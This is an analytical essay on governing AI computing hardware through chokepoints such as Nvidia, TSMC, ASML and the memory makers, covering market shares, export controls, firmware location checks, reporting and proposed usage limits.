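### Chokepoints and the will to use them

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed the best-known theory of how governments use companies at the centre of world trade, which they call weaponized interdependence. Networks for money, information and goods tend to have a few hubs that nearly everyone has to use. GeopolX's *Henry Farrell & Abraham Newman* summarises two ways a government can exploit a hub. The government can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or shut a rival out (the "chokepoint effect").

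Nvidia gives the United States both. Its customer lists and tracking software show who has chips, and an export licence can stop a sale.

According to the same summary, a government needs legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions willing to use it. The United States clearly has jurisdiction over Nvidia, and the company cannot escape it. But Nvidia can use its influence to make officials less willing to exercise that jurisdiction.

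SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to arrange payments, is a useful comparison. In 2012 the European Union made it disconnect Iranian banks. SWIFT is a cooperative owned by thousands of banks, and it lost little by dropping Iran. Nvidia had far more reason to resist because it was asked to give up a market that Huang valued at $50 billion a year.

The US government now has a financial interest in Nvidia's sales. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) treats the revenue-share deals as part of a wider shift in which deal-making is displacing US policy on technology competition. When the government takes a quarter of the revenue from H200 sales, it loses money by refusing a licence. The sums are tiny relative to the federal budget, so this is probably a weak motive. But a president who has presented the sales as a good deal for taxpayers may find it more awkward to stop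 them.

Other countries can also retaliate. Farrell writes in *The Weaponized World Economy* that the United States exploited chokepoints on its own for more than two decades but now faces powers that have chokepoints too. One example is China's control of rare earth magnets, which American officials cited when they allowed H20 sales again.

Even friendly governments may worry about depending on a hub in another country. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on the lessons of Cold War export controls, quotes Farrell and Newman's description of Washington as "a spider at the heart of a global web". Kill switches in American chips would add to that worry.

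A dominant vendor is also a single point of failure. Ansari explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that physical attacks on chips do not scale well because the attacker has to open each one. A backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, however, would be in every chip of a production run. If someone stole the secret keys needed to forge location replies from any Nvidia chip, regulators could no longer trust location checks on most of the world's AI computing power. With four vendors, the same theft would affect only one company's chips, though attackers would have four targets and might find one with poor security.

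### How much a rule on Nvidia alone would cover

Huxiu puts Nvidia's share of the AI accelerator market at about 90%, but that figure probably leaves out most of the TPUs that Google uses itself. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts Nvidia's share of global AI computing power, which matters more to a regulator, at just over 60%. A rule that covered every Nvidia chip and no others would therefore apply to about 60% of that computing power, or about 30% if Nvidia's share halved.

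Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, mostly in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A rule that covered only Nvidia would therefore miss most of the hardware of one of the leading AI developers.

Voronoi's *Ranked* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents: 2.96 million for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. The table uses these figures to show how much new computing power a rule would cover at Nvidia's current share and at half that share.

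| Companies covered | End of 2025 | Nvidia's share halves, Google gains the rest | Nvidia's share halves, Huawei or newcomers gain the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 66% | 33% | 33% |
| Nvidia and Google | 87% | 87% | 54% |
| Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon | 97% | 97% | 64% |

A rule on the four American companies would cover nearly all AI chips, however the companies divided the market. It would lose coverage only if buyers moved to Huawei or to new companies that the rule did not name. American regulators therefore need most of the world's AI chips to come from a few companies under American law, but they don't need Nvidia to dominate.

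Four large vendors might be easier to govern than one. Officials could compare what the vendors told them, and the vendors would not always want the same policies. Microsoft and Amazon, which design some chips but also buy huge numbers from Nvidia, supported the GAIN AI Act while Nvidia opposed it. The vendors could still unite against a rule that burdened them all, as chipmakers often do through the Semiconductor Industry Association. Sastry and colleagues mention that competition authorities have been seeking to open up these markets. More competition would not make AI much harder to govern unless the number of vendors grew well beyond a handful.

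Competition may eventually weaken Nvidia's dominance. Huxiu cites about 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs, though potential competitors admit that they still lack scale. The large cloud companies are closer to offering an alternative. Google delivered TPU systems to customers' own data centres for the first time in the second quarter of 2026 and expects most of the revenue from such sales in 2027, according to Tunguz's *Google Cloud hyperscaler to hardware*. Amazon is ahead of Microsoft in selling its chips to outside customers, according to analysts cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Nvidia's rivals may gain ground only slowly, according to Hindustan Times.

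A buyer who dislikes a safeguard on Nvidia's chips will therefore have more alternatives in 2027 than in 2024. Governments can avoid this problem by writing rules for a class of chips, as BIS does with TPP. Nvidia's voluntary measures cover only its own chips, so its tracking software, for example, does not locate TPUs.

A rule's coverage also depends on whether it applies to chips that customers already own. Suppose that it covers only new Nvidia chips, that the company keeps its 65.5% of new computing power, and that nobody retires old chips. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity grows about 3.3 times a year. After one year, the rule would cover:

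(3.3 − 1) ÷ 3.3 × 65.5% ≈ 46%

After two years, capacity would be 10.9 times what it is today:

(10.9 − 1) ÷ 10.9 × 65.5% ≈ 59%

With half of Nvidia's current share, the results would be 23% and 30%. Fast growth therefore makes up for much of the delay caused by regulating only new chips.

A firmware update could work sooner because it could also cover many chips already in use. Ansari notes that the H100 already contains security hardware that could support location checks. If the update could not cover the older A100 family, regulators would lose little. By Epoch AI's estimates, all the A100s and A800s sold since the start of 2022 total about 320,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a ninth of what Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

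High coverage may still leave a dangerous gap. In the two-year example, the exempt older chips would make up only 9% of the total but would have as much computing power as the whole world has today. A regulator who wanted a general picture of the industry could mostly ignore that gap, but it would matter a great deal to one trying to prevent a single secret training run.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows how much is still unknown about who owns AI chips and where they are. It reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. It had found the buildings that house just 15% of the chips, although it had looked only for large sites.

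### TSMC, the memory makers and ASML

Other companies dominate their part of the supply chain even more than Nvidia does. TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and its customers include Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. If TSMC counted the chips it made for each designer, it would cover nearly all of the 97% in the table above, and a fall in Nvidia's share would not change that.

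| Control point | How concentrated it is | What it could help to oversee | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | The only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines | Who can build the most advanced chip factories | Takes years to affect the supply of chips |
| SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Nearly all high-bandwidth memory | How many chips anyone can make | Cannot tell who uses the finished chips |
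| TSMC | Nearly all advanced AI chips | How many chips each designer receives | Loses sight of chips after delivery |
| Nvidia | Just over 60% of computing power | First buyers, location, firmware | Covers only its own chips |
| Five largest cloud companies | 71% of computing power | Who uses the chips, and how much | Cannot see chips that others own |

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, because there are so few factories, packaging plants and memory makers. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

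Governments have not found dominant vendors clearly easier to regulate. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019 and began requiring licences for some less advanced machines in 2023. Like Nvidia, ASML complied with the rules and sold what they allowed. It still earned more than a third of its revenue in China in 2024, because many of its older machines remained legal to sell there.

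TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei in 2020 because of an American rule. Taiwan did not add Huawei to its own export control list until 2025. The American rule did not stop every order, because TSMC-made processors turned up in Huawei's AI chips in 2024 after a middleman had ordered them. The controls on high-bandwidth memory were also American, and Chinese companies stockpiled the memory before those controls took effect.

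Washington thus did much of the work of regulating other countries' companies, and most of the affected jobs and profits were not American. These companies' own governments have even more reason to protect them than the United States has to protect Nvidia. TSMC is central to Taiwan's economy and arguably to its defence. War on the Rocks argues that the global production network behind TSMC helps deter a Chinese attack. A Taiwanese government will think hard before letting foreign inspectors decide which of TSMC's orders may go ahead.

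### Whether Nvidia would build the safeguards

Much of the technical research assumes that chip companies will cooperate, or does not address the question. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could monitor every new chip, but state that they did not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. Their conclusion is therefore about engineering, not about whether Nvidia, TSMC or their governments would agree.

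*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), by contrast, focuses on cooperation. It argues that the main obstacle to governing AI through hardware is persuading companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and AMD to adopt safeguards before the law requires them. It suggests that manufacturers would prefer one international standard to several sets of national rules. This is plausible, since Nvidia has had to design special chips for China, but no country yet requires such safeguards in all AI chips, so for now Nvidia is choosing between a new requirement and none. The paper also suggests that public funds could pay for early use of chips with these safeguards in health systems and schools, which would give manufacturers some initial demand.

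A government could also buy the research it needs. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a defence contract for Nvidia to design verification hardware, and notes that the US government could use the Defense Production Act to require the company to prioritise it. Nvidia would then earn money from the work and could not delay it in favour of other orders, but officials would still rely on the company's engineers to judge when the design was good enough. They could reduce that dependence by buying the finished chips and paying independent experts to try to break into them.

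The most ambitious designs need the chip company's help from the start. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. The second processor could confirm the chip's approximate location, limit the computing power used to train a model, or prove to another country that the owner was keeping an agreement without revealing the owner's data.

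Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such features, and that chips with those features would take another four years to become widespread. The second estimate may be too pessimistic, because if capacity keeps growing 3.3 times a year, chips made in the first year after the features were ready would provide 70% of the world's computing power by the end of that year. The development time is harder to shorten, and Nvidia would largely control it for its own products.

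### Reporting, location checks and usage limits

Nvidia's dominance helps most with location checks, matters much less for reporting, and makes usage limits both easier to impose and more dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, five include reports on how much computing power people use, and four include kill switches.

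Reporting depends mainly on the cloud companies, because they know who rents the chips and for how long. Ansari considers their billing records usable today and customer identity checks achievable soon. Five companies own most of the computing power by Epoch AI's count, so a government could get most of the information without Nvidia. The main exception is the neoclouds, which are numerous and often depend on Nvidia for their chips. Nvidia can demand information from them that a foreign regulator might struggle to get.

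Location checks need the cooperation of the company that controls the chips' keys and firmware, so having one large vendor is an advantage. They are also cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that the software method, with several dozen trusted servers around the world, would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. Nvidia takes in that much in under two minutes at its late 2026 rate of sales. Its own tracking software leaves little doubt that the basic function is feasible, but the company made it compulsory for foreign neoclouds only after a scandal. The delay was probably more political than technical, although the software has not been proven to withstand a determined smuggler.

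The arguments about capture and expertise now apply mostly to the details of location checks. Officials still have to decide how accurate the checks must be, how many checks a chip can miss and which customers are exempt. Nvidia knows more than officials do about all three, and it will gain if the rules are lenient.

Usage limits are much less developed. Ansari says meters that count a chip's operations and switches built into the hardware need years of research. He calls remote disablement politically "speculative" because countries that import chips would give a foreign government control over important infrastructure. Better engineering would not remove that objection, and neither would more American vendors, because other countries have at least as much reason to fear Washington as to fear Nvidia. Some researchers propose that a chip should obey a restriction only if several governments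 approve it. This would make the system more acceptable abroad, but Ansari notes that nobody has yet worked it out in detail.
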